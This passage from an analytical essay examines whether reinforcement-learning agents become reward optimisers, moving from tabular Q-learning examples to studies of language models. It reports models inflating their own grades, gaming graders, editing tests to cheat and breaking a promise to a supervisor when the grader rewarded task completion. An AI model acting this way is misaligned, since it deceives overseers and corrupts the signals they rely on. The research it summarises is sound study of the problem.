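An epsilon-greedy robot sometimes presses the button by accident. Each press has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 8, or 8.2, so with a step size of 0.5 the estimate for pressing passes 8 on the sixth press. If a tenth of the robot's actions are random, six presses take about 120 steps on average. The robot then presses the button whenever it acts greedily, and its estimates approach 10 for pressing and 9.8 for cleaning. It now prefers reward without cleaning, and would give up cleaning if cleaning stopped giving a reward. By Turner's definition it has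 become a reward optimiser, although nothing in its table represents reward as distinct from cleaning or pressing.

Turner accepts that an agent that hits the button by chance early in training will become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of hitting it. In Turner's example, an agent has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and could cross a maze to reach a blueberry, which gives 100. If the agent predicts that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry seeker, it can refuse to explore the maze. One critic replied that an agent able to predict the effect of the reward could also predict the reward itself, and would go for the blueberry.

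The critic is right if the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward, but Turner is right if it ranks them by how many raspberries they lead to. The epsilon-greedy robot can't avoid exploring, because its designer fixed how often it acts at random.

### Selection for reward

Christiano replies that gradient descent should tend to find policies that aim at reward. Once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because no realistic reward measures the task perfectly.

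Suppose a model can solve nine problems in ten. A grader accepts every correct answer, rejects every admission of failure, and accepts half of the confident wrong answers. A model that aims at the task and admits failure when stuck gets an average reward of 0.9, while one that aims at reward and gives a confident wrong answer when stuck gets 0.95.

But a model that merely has a habit of sounding confident when stuck also gets 0.95. Turner makes the general point that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that care about fitness as such.

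Christiano's argument is more convincing when training covers many different tasks. An agent that relied on habits would need a separate one for each grader's weaknesses, whereas finding out what the grader rewards and doing it works on every task. Turner also allows that training on many tasks might strengthen reward-focused thinking, because many tasks would reinforce it while few would reinforce any particular habit. We can't tell from either argument how large this advantage is for a real network, so the question is partly empirical.

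### A frozen network that follows reward

The writer Gwern Branwen gives a different reply, that a model-free method can train a network which itself keeps track of reward. Gwern's example is a machine with two arms, of which only the left gives reward. A simple network that receives no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left arm because of that reward. If we then stop training and swap the arms, it keeps pulling left forever, like the frozen table on the three-state ring.

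Suppose we instead train a recurrent network, which has a memory. During training, we show it its past rewards and swap the arms from time to time. After training stops, its parameters no longer change, but it can still respond to a swap. It pulls the wrong arm a few times, gets nothing and changes to the other arm.

We can calculate how many failures the network should see before it switches arms. Suppose the good arm pays half the time and the bad arm never pays, and before any failures the odds that a swap has just happened are 1 to 20. A failure is certain if the arms have been swapped and has a probability of one half if they haven't, so each consecutive failure doubles the odds of a swap. The odds are 16 to 20 after four failures and 32 to 20 after five, so the network should switch after the fifth. (This ignores the chance of a second swap during the run of failures.) A network trained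 on enough swaps can learn to behave as if it had done this calculation.

The example refutes the general claim that a policy trained by a model-free method can't adjust to reward. The recurrent network passes the retargeting test with its learning switched off, which a frozen Q-table can't do. But passing the test doesn't show that the network would prefer reward to the task, because on this machine getting the reward is the whole task. The rule "after five failures in a row, change arms" would produce the same behaviour without any estimate of odds. And if someone faked the rewards shown to the network, it would follow the fake ones.

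Other participants in the debate distinguish the algorithm's target from the policy's, which helps separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that training selected the policy for its reward, that the policy is optimal for that reward, and that the policy chooses its actions in order to get reward. A gradient on expected reward supports the first claim. The convergence theorem goes further and supports the second. Neither supports the third, but Turner's definition doesn't require the third claim because it depends only on choices.

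### The signal and the task behind it

"Reward" can mean the number that reaches the learner or the achievement that the number is supposed to measure. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, separates the two in natural agents. On this view, signals such as a sweet taste are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind aims at. Similarly, a retinal signal carries information about an object's distance, but we perceive the object rather than the signal.

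De Font-Reaulx points out that a TD learner with a lookup table still converges to the true values of a hidden quantity if it learns from a signal that is right on average for every transition. The Bellman equation contains only the expected reward, so replacing the quantity with an unbiased signal doesn't change the fixed point. In this case we can't use the fixed point to decide whether the learner aims at the signal or at what the signal measures.

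If the reward signal is biased, a learner that maximises it may not maximise real value. Suppose fruit is really worth 1 and cake 0.2, but the learner's taste signals are 1 for fruit and 1.5 for cake. A Q-learner's table then settles with cake above fruit. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent could discount a signal it knew to be misleading, and so would have no reason to manufacture one. But the agent would need a belief about where the signal comes from. The Q-learning update includes no such belief and uses the number received as the reward, so its fixed point reflects the bias.

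This matters most when the agent can alter the number. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove a result about wireheading, which means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a tampering action is available in every state and always produces a reward of 1, and no task action has an expected reward above some limit m below 1. Tampering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could earn. A task action gives at most m now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so in Q* tampering is worth at least 1 − m more than any task action, in every state. For the cleaning robot, m is 0.8 and the difference is 0.2, which matches the estimates of 10 and 9.8.

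It is a strong assumption that tampering is always available. If the robot first had to walk k steps to the button without reward, going there would be worth γᵏ/(1 − γ) and cleaning forever 0.8/(1 − γ). It would go only if γᵏ were above 0.8, so it would walk at most 2 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 22 with 0.99. Whether the robot tampers at the fixed point can therefore depend on the discount factor, which designers often choose for technical reasons.

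Africa and Ting also trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. They used REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade.

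When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score of its summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external grading. Its grades exceeded the external scores by about 0.92 on average, but by about 0.55 even when grades didn't affect the reward, so the link to reward accounted for only about 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-grading for reward inflated grades by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades too, but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right.

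These models had no table and no Bellman equation, but they met the exploration requirement where it mattered because a high grade is easy to find by chance. The experiment doesn't show that reward was their goal, because a habit of writing high grades would produce the same results. Africa and Ting could have tested this by telling the trained models that low grades would now earn the reward and checking which grades they wrote.

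*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes similar shortcuts in four test environments, one of which had a score field that the model could manipulate. In some cases the models' ordinary scores stayed the same or improved as a shortcut spread, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the shortcut.

### Testing what language models believe about their graders

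Turner's 2022 argument assumed that an agent learns about reward only after training has shaped its other aims. In 2025 Turner added a note that this assumption overlooked pretraining. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward, graders and AI training, so when reinforcement learning begins, the model may already have thoughts about reward that the training can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still does not expect it to result from ordinary training.

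A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it maximises reward. Turner notes that if a model writes that an action will get more reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI systems, pursuing reward for the sake of something else, or valuing reward for itself. A more informative test is to change what the model believes about its reward and see whether its choices change.

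Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI and others for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. To change these beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of Python code and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. They measured reward-seeking by the difference between the two copies' code.

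Each part of the design rules out another explanation. The users' preference is the opposite of the grader's because a model might otherwise infer that users like whatever the grader likes and write that way to please them. The documents never describe a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs by training because models often recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test.

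Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for the grader and leadership models. For the model trained to please users, it showed a slight preference for the grader over users in three of four evaluations, which they attribute to weak training.

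They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader's style grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Its preferences changed much less when the documents set users, leadership and an invented EU law against one another. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

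In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
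|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. The main effect was therefore that it became honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5 the average shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents didn't mention the cheats, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the larger shifts.

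These experiments are a kind of retargeting test of the policy. The extra training didn't reward any behaviour, but the model's choices changed when its beliefs about reward changed. This is better evidence about what the policy aims at than any convergence theorem could give, and it favours Christiano's expectation over Turner's. However, the evidence comes from a single reinforcement-learning run and mostly short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that the documents changed the model in other ways.

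The result also doesn't fully meet Turner's definition. A model that breaks its promise both completes the task and pleases the grader, so it isn't choosing reward without the task. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked the late checkpoint for an odd number, a block of data beside the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues selected this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such choices occur. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

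Turner has said that a system would count against the prediction if, after ordinary reinforcement learning, it chose reward without the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 checkpoints did what they believed the grader rewarded, but these tests didn't show them tampering with the grader.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 instead examines a model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool to translate this activity into text, and checked the results with a second method because the tool's output sometimes includes invented details. The model was a different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released. In coding environments where the model could exploit its grader, signs that it was aware of being graded increased over training, usually without any mention in its written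 reasoning. Most of the time it seemed only to register that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to consider how to satisfy the grader.

When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model received less reward for its behaviour in those environments. It also flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct less and declared less often that it was following instructions. The substance of its code changed little. So the model's awareness of the grader helped it earn reward, as we would expect from Christiano's argument, but mainly by changing how it presented its work. Anthropic found little of this awareness in transcripts of the model's real use within the company.

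### Which ascription supports the description better

For Q-learning with a lookup table, the fixed point supports the claim that a trained agent maximises reward better than an objective function does, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the environment doesn't respond to its policy. The greedy policy is then optimal from every state, and we can work out in advance whether the agent will choose reward over the task. The cleaning robot will, because pressing the button is worth 10 and cleaning is worth 9.8. If the button gave 0.7 instead, we would predict from the same fixed-point equation that the robot keeps cleaning. Q-learning doesn't descend the squared TD error, so that error would be a poor substitute for the fixed point.

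For a policy gradient method that trains without a critic, the objective that training climbs is the natural evidence to cite, but it supports only the claim that training selected the policy for reward, or for something close to reward, in the situations that came up. A fixed point adds little, because the gradient can be zero at a policy that is far from the best. The gradient is also close to zero when the policy almost never tries the better action, which is another form of Turner's point about exploration.

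Deep Q-networks are closer in form to reward maximisers than policy gradient agents are, because their policies choose the action with the highest estimated reward. But the estimates may be wrong, and for actions the network has rarely tried, we can't tell how wrong from its loss or its fixed-point equation. The case for calling a program a reward maximiser is stronger if it plans. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches through possible moves and scores finished games only by who won, so with enough search it will sacrifice pieces to make a win more certain. If a program works out the expected reward of its options when it acts, we can call it a reward maximiser because of how it chooses, even if its learning never reached a fixed point.
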